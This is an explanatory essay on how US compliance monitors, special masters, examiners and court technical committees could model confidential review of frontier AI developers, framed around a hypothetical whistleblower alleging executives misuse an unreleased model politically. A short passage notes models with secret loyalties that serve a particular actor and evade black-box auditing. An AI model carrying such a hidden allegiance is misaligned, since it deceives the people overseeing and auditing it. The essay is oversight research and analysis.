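# Monitors, special masters and examiners as models for confidential early review of AI developers

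## The problem of checking an allegation from outside, and the kinds of reviewer

Courts, prosecutors and regulators in the United States have long sent independent outsiders into companies to inspect them and report back. These outsiders have titles such as compliance monitor, special master and examiner, and their powers differ considerably. Here, "reviewer" means any of them, and "appointing authority" means the court, prosecutor, regulator or company board that chooses the reviewer and receives the report.

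Some researchers now want outsiders to look inside frontier AI developers too, meaning the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information cannot show whether such a company is safe, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They mainly had regular checks in mind, and an accusation is harder to deal with than a regular check.

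In a hypothetical case, an employee of a frontier AI developer tells a government official that the chief executive and a few colleagues are secretly using an unreleased model to plan and write a political campaign for candidates they favour. The employee has seen only a few screens of this, and the official cannot see the model or its logs. The explanation may also be innocent, because AI companies test their own models for political manipulation, and a glimpse of such a test would look much like actual misuse.

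If the official acts on the report or makes it public, and it is false, the company loses customers and investors, and the people accused may never fully clear their names. Even an ordinary criminal investigation does some of this damage. In May 2025 the Justice Department told its criminal prosecutors to minimize the "length and collateral impact" of their investigations, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates Part 1*. If the official waits and the report is true, the campaign goes ahead, and the leaders have time to hide or destroy evidence.

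Suppose that acting publicly on a false report does harm F, and ignoring a true one does harm H. If the report has a probability p of being true, the expected harm is (1 − p)F from acting and pH from waiting, so acting is better when p is greater than F/(F + H). If H is nine times F, the threshold is 10%. The difficulty is that the official has no good way to tell a report that is 5% likely to be true from one that is 30% likely.

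A reviewer who could look inside the company and find the right answer would be worth any cost below the smaller of those two expected costs, which at the threshold is 0.9F. The cost of a review includes the harm it does. If news of the review gets out, an innocent company may suffer most of F anyway, which is the main reason to keep the review confidential. The calculation also overstates the value of a real reviewer, who can be wrong and slow.

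### What the developer holds

The developer probably has enough material to answer the question. Its access logs record who used which model and when, and its transcripts record the requests a model received, its reasoning and its actions. A reviewer can run the exact model in question using its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it behave as it does. Training records show which data and methods went into the model and what changed between versions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep a change log for each new version, and treats the exact version as necessary for reconstructing an incident. Staff can also testify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that interviews and whistleblowers can help verify loosely defined commitments, whereas technical checks are often limited to narrow claims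 about a model.

The logs and transcripts, if they exist, are the most important evidence for checking the employee's allegation. The items to report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) include whether a developer logs all interactions with the models it uses internally. An outsider cannot assume the record is complete, especially when the accused run the company and may be able to switch the logging off.

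The weights and training records become important if someone has altered the model itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes models that secretly advance the interests of a particular actor, such as an executive at an AI company. Proof-of-concept versions can already evade black-box auditing, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Five kinds of reviewer

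A **compliance monitor** checks whether a company is keeping the promises it made to settle a case. In criminal cases, the settlement is often a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), in which prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company meets certain conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice also uses monitors in civil settlements, where the term means any third party assigned to check the opposing party's compliance.

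A **special master** is someone a judge appoints to carry out defined tasks in a court case. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 53. Masters*, these can be tasks the parties consent to, certain fact-finding at trial, or matters before and after trial that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. The judge's order must state the master's duties and any ex parte contact the master may have, meaning communication with the judge or one party while the other side is absent. The U.S. Court of International Trade's similar *Rule 53. Masters* expressly lists "any investigation or enforcement duties" among the duties the order must state.

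An **examiner** is an independent person who investigates the bankrupt company in a US bankruptcy case. Under *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the court orders the investigation, and the United States Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints the examiner with the court's approval. The company's managers can stay in their jobs during the investigation.

An **interim monitor** watches a company while a case against it is still open, to keep it from destroying records, moving assets or continuing the disputed conduct. This role is the hardest of the five to describe in general because nearly everything about it depends on the order that creates it.

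A **technical committee** is a panel of experts, set up under a court judgment, with access to a company's code and systems. The current example oversees Google under the *Final Judgment* (2025) in the government's search antitrust case. It needs software and AI engineers, privacy and security specialists and business analysts, according to *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a blueprint from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University.

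These reviewers differ from an ordinary auditor, who compares a company's claims and practices with a standard, usually on a schedule and usually as the company's paid contractor. Brundage and colleagues want stronger auditing for AI and define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides. Only at the highest level can the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. This is a problem for the official, because the employee alleges deception by the company's leaders.

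An internal investigation by a law firm can be thorough and fast, but the firm's client is the company. The company can usually decide what information to release, and the people who instruct the lawyers may be the people under suspicion. By contrast, Morford (2008), in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, states that a compliance monitor is neither the company's attorney nor an employee or agent of the government, and that the company may not ask a monitor for legal advice.

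A government inspector works for the state and gathers material that the state can use in court. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) against Microsoft provided for both government inspection and a technical committee. Government representatives could inspect source code, interview staff and use the results in legal proceedings. The technical committee had much the same access, but nobody could put its findings in evidence in an enforcement proceeding, and its members could not testify. A company therefore has less to fear from showing its code to such a committee, but the government can also do less with what the committee finds.

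| | Compliance monitor under a DPA | Special master | Examiner | Interim monitor | Technical committee (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints?** | Prosecutors, normally from the company's list of candidates | The judge; parties may suggest names | The US Trustee, with the court's approval | A court or regulator | The court; three groups of parties pick one member each, and a majority of those three picks two more |
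| **At what stage?** | After a settlement | Before, during or after trial | During a bankruptcy, before the court confirms a plan | While a case is open | After judgment |
| **With what access?** | As the agreement provides | As the order provides; can compel evidence when holding an evidentiary hearing | As the investigation requires, under the court's supervision | As the order provides | Source code, algorithms, systems, documents, premises, staff interviews |
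| **Reporting to whom?** | Prosecutors and the company | The judge, normally with copies to the parties | The bankruptcy court | The court or regulator | The plaintiffs, every three months for three years and then every six |
| **Who pays?** | The company | One or more parties, or a fund within the case | The debtor | Usually the company | Google |
| **What becomes public?** | Usually little | The report, unless the judge orders otherwise | Usually the report | Depends on the order | No reports or statements from the committee, unless the court allows it |

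### Before or after a finding

For the employee's allegation, the stage at which a reviewer is appointed matters most. The best-known reviewers are appointed after an admission of wrongdoing or a public finding, meaning an official or published conclusion that a company or its leaders did something wrong.

Compliance monitors are the clearest case. A company that signs a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) normally admits to a written statement of facts about its misconduct before a monitor is appointed. Courts have little to do with choosing the monitor. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the current procedure for the Justice Department's Criminal Division. After signing, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and recommend one, a standing committee votes on the recommendation,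 the head of the division reviews it, and the Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision. The parties try to finish within 60 business days of signing (about twelve weeks). *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) allows for exceptions in which antitrust prosecutors only recommend a candidate and the court or its Probation Office makes the selection.

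This kind of monitor has the wrong job for the official's purposes. Morford wrote that the monitor's mandate "is not to investigate historical misconduct", although some understanding of the past may help in judging whether the company's reforms work. That limit makes sense when the company has already admitted the facts, but in the official's case nobody has established them.

Google's technical committee has the kind of access that the allegation calls for, but it too came late, after the court had determined that Google had maintained monopolies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). The timing also affects how much of the evidence a company may see. In the same court's *Order* (2026), Judge Amit Mehta refused Google automatic access to everything that third parties had submitted and the committee had considered. He worried that such access would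 deter people from coming forward, and noted that Google had cited no authority entitling a defendant, after judgment, to the disclosure it would get in ordinary pretrial discovery. A company with no finding against it would presumably have a better claim to see what its accuser said, which would make the employee harder to protect.

An interim review, which takes place before any court, regulator or company has found wrongdoing, therefore needs other models. Special masters are one possibility, because a judge can appoint a master before deciding who is liable. But that requires a lawsuit, and the employee has only made a report. Masters' pretrial work is also mostly something other than monitoring. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, lists assistance with pretrial proceedings, case management and settlement among a master's tasks before liability is decided,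 and places monitoring at the remedy stage. An interim monitor arrives at a better time to inspect a company, but also only after someone has opened a case.

The examiner is the closest fit on timing, because the investigation can start before anyone has proved wrongdoing. The bankruptcy statute lets an examiner investigate "any allegations" of fraud, dishonesty or misconduct by current or former management. The court cannot refuse a request for an examiner if the company has more than $5 million of certain unsecured debts, a small sum for a frontier AI developer. In *In re FTX Trading* (Restrepo, 2024), a federal appeals court held that an examiner was mandatory at the collapsed cryptocurrency company once the US Trustee had asked for one.

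An examiner can be appointed only when a company is in bankruptcy, and the examiner's work is seldom confidential. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent Demand for Examiners in Major Chapter 11 Cases Highlights Ambiguity* explains that examiners can publicize their results and recommend further legal action. The U.S. Trustee (2023) counted this publicity as a benefit in the FTX case, because public reports expose misconduct and build confidence in the bankruptcy system. But FTX had already collapsed by then, and a solvent AI developer whose leaders may be innocent has far more to lose from a published report.

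## Compliance monitors under deferred prosecution agreements

A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) gives prosecutors strong leverage over a company. The company admits the facts of its misconduct, promises not to contradict them in public, and normally waives the time limit on prosecution and its right to a speedy trial. Prosecutors then put the charge on hold, usually for up to three years. If they decide that the company has broken its promises, they can take the case to trial and use its admissions as evidence.

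Non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) and plea agreements can also come with a monitor. An NPA has similar terms to a DPA, but prosecutors file no charge. In a plea agreement, the company pleads guilty. According to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), the US Justice Department signed eight DPAs and six NPAs in 2025. Most companies that settle get no monitor. When prosecutors want continued oversight, they usually require the company to report on its own progress instead.

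### From the settlement to the final certificate

After signing the agreement, the company has about 20 business days to send prosecutors three to five candidates for monitor. The candidates certify that they have no stake in the company and no recent ties to it. Under the 2025 memo by Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, prosecutors judge the candidates on their experience, independence, resources and plans for keeping costs down. If prosecutors reject the list, they can ask for more names, and the company gets another 20 business days to find them.

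The monitor then writes a work plan, which prosecutors receive and the company may comment on. In *Building Trust From Day One*, the lawyer Bloom (2026) recommends making the plan as detailed as possible, specifying the lines of work, the data to collect, the dates of site visits, and the points at which the company and the government can respond. A detailed plan protects the company from what Bloom calls "the runaway monitor", whose inquiry keeps growing. The monitor can also point to the plan when a manager asks why a document is relevant.

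Monitors have broad access to the companies they oversee. Gibson Dunn compared the terms of three recent monitorships, at the commodity trader Glencore, the defence contractor Raytheon and TD Bank. The monitors could see the companies' facilities, policies, internal systems and records, and could talk to employees. They typically ran their own tests and did not have to rely on the companies'.

The monitor is not the company's lawyer, so attorney-client privilege does not cover what employees say in interviews with the monitor, and the company may lose privilege over documents it hands over. Bloom advises monitors to design their requests so that they get the information they need without making the company choose between withholding privileged documents and risking the privilege. Foreign data protection laws and employment law can also restrict what the company may share.

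Companies usually accept general questions about their structure and compliance staff. According to Bloom, they often start to resist when the monitor asks about the original wrongdoing or current whistleblower allegations. They may fear that the monitor is reopening a case they have already paid to close. Bloom recommends explaining in the work plan how such questions serve future compliance. That would not help a reviewer checking an employee's allegation about a frontier AI developer, because the whole review would consist of the questions companies resist most.

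Monitors normally write a first report with recommendations, then return for follow-up reviews to see whether the company has carried them out. In the monitorships that Gibson Dunn examined, the monitor sends each report to the company and the department at the same time, which stops the company from holding back the final version. The monitor may show the company a draft first but does not have to. A draft gives the company a chance to correct factual mistakes and mark trade secrets.

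At the end of a monitorship, the monitor usually certifies whether the compliance programme is reasonably designed and working. In all Criminal Division corporate settlements, the company's leaders must also certify, under penalty of law, that they have put an effective programme in place. Galeotti treats this second certification as a reason why some companies don't need a monitor. It would be much less reliable for AI developers, because the leaders signing it might be the people under suspicion.

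### When the company rejects a recommendation

A company under a traditional monitorship must adopt each of the monitor's recommendations within a set time unless it successfully contests the recommendation with the Justice Department, which has the final say. Agreements commonly let the company object that a recommendation is too burdensome, impractical or unlawful, and propose another way to reach the same goal. The company and the monitor try to resolve the dispute themselves before going to prosecutors.

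Morford's 2008 memo was less strict about monitors' recommendations. A company did not have to adopt every one, but if it refused one, the company or the monitor was supposed to report the refusal and the company's reasons to the government. Prosecutors could then consider the refusal when deciding whether the company had met its obligations. In 2010 another acting deputy attorney general, Gary Grindler, added guidance on the department's role in resolving disputes between companies and monitors.

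Galeotti somewhat favors the company. Prosecutors should not necessarily read a company's objection as a failure to take compliance seriously, although they should not treat a monitor's appropriate requests as intrusions by default. The monitor, the company and the government must also meet at least twice a year, partly to guard against overreach by the monitor.

Boeing has a much looser arrangement. Its 2021 DPA over the alleged concealment of software failures from the aviation regulator included no monitor. Prosecutors later alleged that Boeing had breached the agreement, but in 2025 they agreed to withdraw the charge and signed an NPA that required an "independent compliance consultant". According to Gibson Dunn, Boeing chooses the consultant with the department's approval, they write the work plan together, and the consultant's reports include Boeing's input. Boeing can turn down a recommendation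 if it gives a reason. The agreement does not address the consultant's access to information.

### Justice Department policy from 2008 to 2026

Under the Morford memo, prosecutors were to weigh a monitor's potential benefits against its cost and its effect on the company's operations. Later officials kept this basic test, but in 2018 Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, made it stricter by telling prosecutors to favour a monitor only where there was a clear need and a clear benefit relative to the cost. He expected many settlements to need no monitor.

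In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco withdrew any suggestion that the department disfavoured monitors. In September 2022, she gave prosecutors ten factors to consider and directed the department's components to adopt public selection procedures. A Department of Justice (2023) policy implemented this directive for all US Attorneys' Offices. The Criminal Division's own procedures changed less. Polite (2023), in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, described the new version as much the same in substance and purpose as Benczkowski's.

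The friendlier policy did not produce a lasting rise in monitorships. By Bloom's count, the Criminal Division's Fraud Section imposed one monitorship in 2021, five in 2022 and none in 2023.

In May 2025 the Criminal Division turned openly against frequent use of monitors. In a speech quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, Galeotti criticized "unrestrained monitors" and told companies to expect fewer of them. The new memo cut Monaco's ten factors to four:

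1. the risk that the company will repeat criminal conduct that significantly affects US interests
2. whether another government body already oversees the company effectively
3. the state of the company's compliance programme and culture when it settles
4. how mature the company's controls are, and whether it can test and update them itself.

Unlike a bank, a frontier AI developer has no single federal regulator, so the second factor would tend to favour a monitor. The fourth might weigh against one, because these companies already test their systems heavily.

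The memo also controls what monitors can spend. Every settlement that requires a monitor must cap hourly rates, and costs must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime and the company's profits, size and risk. The monitor submits the first work plan with a budget for the whole job, including staff numbers and expected hours, and an updated estimate before each phase. Prosecutors must approve the estimate before the phase begins and give written permission for the monitor to be paid more. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists these cost limits and the joint meetings among the most notable changes.

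Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, a companion memo issued the same day, also called for the department to review existing agreements to see which could end early. Part of this review was already under way. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* describes separate meetings at which companies and their monitors argued to senior officials for or against continuing the monitorships. Officials also asked monitors to stop work and answer questions about their efforts and budgets.

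Two companies' monitorships ended ahead of schedule in 2025, Glencore's on March 19 and NatWest Markets' on September 4. Glencore had two monitors, Alex Rene of Ropes & Gray and Katya Jestin of Jenner & Block, originally appointed for three years (Global Relay, *DOJ ends energy giant Glencore's monitorship early*). Glencore said it had made significant progress on compliance. Prosecutors gave the court little explanation, citing their "sole discretion" under the plea agreement (Northey, 2025, *DOJ cuts short oversight of energy behemoth Glencore in bribery case*). The Justice Department reportedly decided to keep the monitor at TD Bank, who had only recently started.

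For four other companies, the whole agreement ended early. The Criminal Division moved to dismiss the charges against ABB, Honeywell and Stericycle months ahead of schedule, and released the chemicals company Albemarle from a non-prosecution agreement more than a year early. The Justice Department said that all four had met their obligations.

New appointments nearly stopped. Gibson Dunn found no monitorship in any Criminal Division settlement in 2025, and Tonolli (2026), in *Takeaways From The DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year In Review*, found none in the Fraud Section's settlements. Bloom counts one for 2025 and none for 2024. Bloom's one may be the Raytheon monitorship, which Gibson Dunn places in 2024. Gibson Dunn's list for 2025 does include court-appointed monitors at two shipping companies that pleaded guilty in pollution cases.

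The approach spread beyond the Criminal Division in March 2026, when the department adopted its first corporate enforcement policy for all components. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that this policy keeps the central elements of the Criminal Division's 2025 version. That version ruled out a monitor in "near miss" cases, where a company cooperates and reforms but its disclosure does not quite qualify it to escape prosecution altogether. In October, the networking company Extreme Networks reached the first near-miss settlement under the 2026 policy, agreeing to pay about $976,000 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First "Near-Miss" Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

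The section that handles corporate enforcement has also moved to a new Fraud Division (Reed Smith, *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Pledges to Ratchet Up Resources*), and it will oversee companies' compliance with their criminal settlements, according to Appel (2026), *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*. Existing settlements still attract political attention. In June 2026, after reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had helped Iran evade sanctions through its platform, a group of Senate Democrats asked for updates on the oversight of the company, which had agreed to a monitor (Law360, *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*).

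On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", its term for AI. The official who co-chairs the task force behind the guidance encouraged companies to monitor their systems in real time and "welcome independent testing". Under Galeotti's third and fourth factors, a developer that did so would probably be less likely to get a monitor after a crime. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. So an official who wants someone to check an allegation at an AI developer cannot expect much from this programme in its present form, even apart from the problem of timing.

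### Why monitors' reports stay secret

Agreements often require the monitor and the government to keep reports confidential. One reason is that employees may say less if they expect their words to appear in the press. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and a report on weak controls can show criminals where to attack.

All of these concerns came up in *United States v. HSBC*, which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided in 2017. HSBC had signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 over failures to stop money laundering and sanctions violations. The trial judge, John Gleeson, approved the agreement but claimed a continuing power to supervise it, and had the government file the monitor's report with the court. An HSBC customer then asked to see the report, and Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version over the objections of the bank and the government.

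The appeals court reversed the order. The public has a presumptive right to see "judicial documents", meaning documents relevant to a court's work, and the court held that this report was not one. Prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and whether it has kept its side of a DPA. Without some sign of government misconduct, Gleeson had no role in supervising the agreement, so the report was not relevant to any judicial task. The ruling did not depend on how harmful publication would be. It protects a report that goes only to prosecutors, but offers much less protection when a company's reviewer reports to a judge who will use the findings to make a decision.

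Outsiders can also seek a monitor's records under freedom of information law. 100Reporters, a nonprofit news organization, sued the Justice Department for papers from the monitorship of Siemens, the German engineering company that pleaded guilty in 2008 over foreign bribery. The monitor was Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister. In 2017 a federal judge in Washington accepted that the department could withhold some deliberative material and confidential business information, but wanted more justification for withholding entire documents when parts might be releasable. A company that shares documents with a federal agency therefore has substantial protection from disclosure, but it cannot be sure that every page will stay secret.

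The legal scholar Veronica Root Martinez argues for more openness in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023). Courts once ordered and supervised much of this work, but prosecutors and agencies now arrange many monitorships by private agreement. The public learns that a company broke the law and will have a monitor, but is often not told whether the company reformed. Customers, investors and other companies could use that information. The argument is strongest for outcomes, because the government can usually describe them without publishing interviews or technical details.

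The case for publishing a reviewer's findings is weaker before anyone has established wrongdoing. HSBC and Siemens had already admitted misconduct, so the public knew why a monitor was there and had reason to ask what had changed. An AI developer cleared by a confidential review would face no public accusation, and publishing even a favourable result would create one. The public would still have an interest in knowing how often such reviews happen and how they end. An appointing authority could perhaps publish yearly totals without naming companies, although with so few frontier AI developers, readers might guess which ones were reviewed.

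### Whether monitors reduce misconduct

In *Corporate Crime* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether DPAs and NPAs were effective, and recommended that it develop some. The GAO also interviewed representatives of 13 companies that had worked with monitors. More than half raised concerns about the monitor's cost, scope or amount of work. Some did not know how far the department could step in to resolve a dispute, a problem that Grindler's 2010 guidance addressed. The interviews were useful evidence about how monitorships were administered, but they could not show whether companies with monitors committed fewer crimes afterwards.

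Comparing later offences at companies with and without monitors is difficult because prosecutors try to send monitors to the companies most likely to reoffend. Suppose that, without monitors, 20% of high-risk companies and 5% of low-risk companies would reoffend. If every high-risk company gets a monitor and monitors halve the risk, 10% of monitored companies will reoffend, compared with 5% of the rest. Monitors would look harmful in the raw figures despite halving the risk. Monitors also find misconduct that would otherwise stay hidden, which further raises the recorded rate of offending at their companies.

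A good study would compare monitored and unmonitored companies with similar offences, histories and controls, using a measure of misconduct that does not depend on monitors finding it. The early terminations of 2025 might eventually help, because a policy change ended some monitorships. But officials chose which ones to end after hearing from both sides, so the companies that lost their monitors may have been safer to begin with.

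Individual cases are weak evidence of whether monitors prevent reoffending. Boeing had no monitor under its 2021 agreement, and prosecutors later alleged a breach, but nobody can know whether a monitor would have prevented it. Even good evidence on reoffending would be only partly relevant to early review of AI developers, where the official needs to know what has already happened.

### What a review before any admission could borrow

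The monitor's work plan is probably the most useful feature to copy. An AI developer facing an unproven allegation has good reason to fear an open-ended search, and a written plan can limit the review to certain models, dates, people and records. A budget for each phase would also help limit it. The plan would need more secrecy than a monitor's, however, because someone who knew which logs would be inspected could delete them. The company would have to preserve those records before anyone under suspicion saw the plan.

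The access terms also transfer, and a monitor's usual rights to systems, records and staff could be extended to model weights, access logs and transcripts. Writing these rights down would be important, because Boeing's agreement contained no access terms. The rule on reports is also worth keeping. The company could correct errors in a draft and mark trade secrets, but the appointing authority would get the final report at the same time as the company. If the allegation concerned the chief executive, the draft would have to go to someone else, such as a director who had not been accused.

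Confidential early review of AI developers would lack the threat that backs a DPA. A company under a DPA cooperates because prosecutors have already filed a charge and have an admission they can use to prove it. A developer that has admitted nothing risks far less by refusing. Its refusal might raise suspicion, but an innocent developer could also refuse, to protect its model weights or on its lawyers' advice. A developer that agreed would negotiate from a stronger position than most companies that accept monitors, so its terms might well be closer to Boeing's than to Glencore's.

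## Special masters and other court appointees

A company in a lawsuit has to obey the judge's orders even if it has admitted nothing, so a court could in principle send a reviewer into a frontier AI developer over its leaders' objections. Federal trial judges have tried several versions of this with other defendants, but appeals courts have usually stopped or narrowed them.

### What Rule 53 allows

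Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint a special master for duties the parties consent to, for some trial work, or for matters before and after trial. The trial ground is the narrowest because it covers only issues that no jury will decide and requires an "exceptional condition" unless the work is an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages.

The judge can refuse to appoint a master even if everyone consents. The committee that revised the rule in 2003 wanted judges to appoint pretrial masters only where the need was clear, according to its notes, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2009). It mentioned investigations as work that a master might do because a judge might not feel free to, but it discussed masters who investigate more fully in the context of enforcing complex court orders after trial.

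Before appointing a master, the judge must hear the parties, and the chosen candidate discloses under oath any conflict of interest that would disqualify a judge. The appointing order must state the master's duties, any ex parte contact, the records the master must keep and file, the deadlines, the master's pay, and how the judge will review the master's work.

The committee advised judges to prohibit ex parte contact between themselves and the master in most cases, and to discourage or prohibit it between the master and the parties. It allowed exceptions, such as a master's private review of documents that may be privileged. A confidential review of an AI developer would need a broad exception, because a reviewer could hardly protect the employee who made the allegation if the company's lawyers joined every conversation.

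If a party objects to the master's findings of fact or conclusions of law, the judge must decide the disputed points afresh. The parties can agree to a more deferential review of the facts or, in some cases, to make the master's factual findings final. Before 2003, judges in non-jury cases had to accept a master's factual findings unless they were clearly wrong. The new standard is fairer to a company that disputes what the master found, but it can make the process slower.

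The judge decides how the parties split the master's fees, considering the amount at stake, each party's means and which party is more to blame for the need for a master. The judge can change the split after deciding the case, so a developer that turned out to be innocent might get some of its money back.

The rule's current text dates from 2009, and no change appears imminent. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) lists proposed amendments to six other rules.

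### The neutral expert

A judge who needs technical help can instead appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, who serves as a witness and does not decide any part of the case. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary of the rules on expert witnesses, the expert tells the parties of any findings, any party can depose the expert, and the judge or any party can call the expert to testify. Each side can cross-examine the expert and still bring its own experts. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in proportions the judge sets.

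Judges seldom use their power to appoint experts. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging 1993), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, examines why and collects techniques that might help judges who are considering an appointment.

In a lawsuit over the employee's allegation, a neutral expert could read the transcripts the developer handed over and say whether they show a real campaign or a test for political manipulation. But Rule 706 gives the expert no power to search the developer's systems for any transcripts the developer left out. Cross-examination would make the expert's opinion more reliable but the findings harder to keep confidential.

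### Judges who delegated the main question

The leading case on excessive delegation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co.* (1957). La Buy, a federal judge in Chicago, had two antitrust suits over shoe repair supplies, one of them brought by 87 repair shop operators. He had already heard years of motions when the plaintiffs in that suit estimated the trial would take six weeks. La Buy asked whether the parties would agree to let a master hear it. They ignored the question, and the next day he sent both suits to a master to take evidence and report findings of fact and conclusions of law. All the parties objected.

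La Buy said his calendar was full and the cases were complex and would take a long time. The Supreme Court held that none of this was exceptional. If a full calendar were enough, judges could send most of their cases to masters. Complexity was a reason to have an experienced judge try the case, and a temporary substitute would usually have less experience. La Buy had come close to "an abdication of the judicial function" by handing over the question of liability. A master could still calculate each plaintiff's damages once the court had decided who was liable. Four justices dissented, but their dispute was about whether the appeals court should have intervened before the cases were over.

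The same problem arose with software forty years later. Microsoft had settled a 1994 antitrust suit by accepting a consent decree, which is a settlement a court can enforce. The decree barred Microsoft from making computer manufacturers license another product to get Windows 95, but let it develop "integrated products". In 1997 the Justice Department asked Judge Jackson to hold Microsoft in contempt for requiring manufacturers to take its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. Jackson found the decree too ambiguous for contempt, but kept the case open to decide what the decree meant. He appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard professor, as special master to supervise discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law.

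Microsoft (1997) complained that it had no chance to check the candidates for bias, and quoted Lessig's writings to show why this mattered. The U.S. Department of Justice defended the appointment, arguing that the matter was urgent and that Lessig knew both the law and the technology. It also argued that a purely technical expert would be no use for supervising fast and complex discovery.

In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ordered Jackson to withdraw the appointment. The judges accepted that masters can help enforce rights that a court has already determined. But the parties' rights had yet to be determined here, and a judge had no discretion to impose a "surrogate judge" to determine them. Nor were the judges persuaded that technical complexity justified the appointment, because the decree was in plain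 English and the uncertainty was about what its drafters had wanted. If the case did become technical, they thought a Rule 706 expert would be far more suitable, because both sides could cross-examine the expert. They did not rule on the claim that Lessig was biased.

The department had also argued that Jackson could save the appointment by reviewing Lessig's work afresh, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed. Fresh review has since become the default, but the committee that made this change in 2003 kept the "exceptional condition" test and intended it to have the same force as before. A judge today would therefore probably face the same objection. In a lawsuit alleging that the developer's leaders used the model for a political campaign, the main question would be whether they did, and the judge could not give that question to a specialist just because the logs are hard to read.

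### The court monitor in *Cobell v. Norton*

In 1996 a group of Native Americans sued the federal government for mismanaging money it held in trust for them. The trial court found in 1999 that officials had breached their duties, and sent the matter back to the government to fix. In April 2001, with both sides' consent, Judge Royce Lamberth appointed Joseph Kieffer to monitor progress at the Interior Department for at least a year. The plaintiffs accepted this instead of seeking more contempt charges, according to the news outlet ICT.

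Kieffer had broad freedom to investigate. He could review all of the department's work on reforming the trust and anything else he considered relevant to it. He could speak privately with anyone, and the department had to pay his fees and give him access to its offices and employees.

Kieffer's reports were very critical. When the first year ended, the department agreed to a second year only if the court narrowed his role. Lamberth accepted only some of its conditions but reappointed him. Four days later, Kieffer attended a heated internal meeting and told senior officials what worried him about their work. In September 2002, Lamberth held the Secretary of the Interior in contempt and made Kieffer a "Special Master-Monitor", who would also manage discovery.

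The appeals judges suspended Kieffer late on the day they heard the case, though neither side had asked them to (Los Angeles Times' *Judges Suspend Court Monitor*). They held in the D.C. Circuit's *Cobell v. Norton* (2003) that Lamberth had no inherent power to impose a monitor with such extensive duties over a party's substantial objection. American judges normally resolve disputes that the parties bring to them, but Kieffer had become "something like a party himself". The court did not object to Kieffer's first year, because the department had consented to it.

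The judges compared Kieffer with the special master in *Ruiz v. Estelle*, a case about unconstitutional prison conditions. That master had unlimited access to the prisons and their records, and could interview staff and inmates in confidence. But he could only check compliance with a court order that spelled out what the prisons had to do, and Kieffer had no such order. The government had already lost on liability in *Cobell*, but even that did not justify an open-ended investigation.

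The D.C. Circuit also held that Kieffer could not serve as special master. As monitor, he had gathered information in private and formed firm opinions about what the department should do, so a reasonable person would doubt his impartiality in a judicial role. For the same reason, someone who inspected an AI developer in confidence probably could not serve as master if a lawsuit followed.

The court described its holding as narrow. The department objected that a judge was intruding on the executive branch, an argument a private AI company could not make. But much of the court's reasoning was about the proper role of courts, and a company's lawyers could use that part.

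### A special master before any charge

In August 2022, FBI agents with a search warrant took about 13,000 documents from Mar-a-Lago, former President Donald Trump's home in Florida. Before prosecutors had charged anyone, Trump filed a civil action asking for a special master to review the documents. The trial judge agreed and barred the government from using the documents in its investigation until the review was over.

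The Eleventh Circuit ended the case that December, holding in *Donald J. Trump v. USA* (2022) that the trial judge had no jurisdiction. A court can interfere in an investigation after a search only in exceptional circumstances. The most important requirement is that the government showed "callous disregard" for the person's constitutional rights, and nobody argued that it had.

Two of Trump's other arguments are relevant to early review. His lawyers suggested to the trial judge that Rule 53 might itself create a right to sue for a special master, but cited no authority. At the appeal hearing, they said a master was needed to find out whether a constitutional violation had happened. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument, which it thought would greatly expand the courts' power to intervene. An interim review of an AI developer would have a similar purpose, since nobody would yet know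 whether the developer had done anything wrong.

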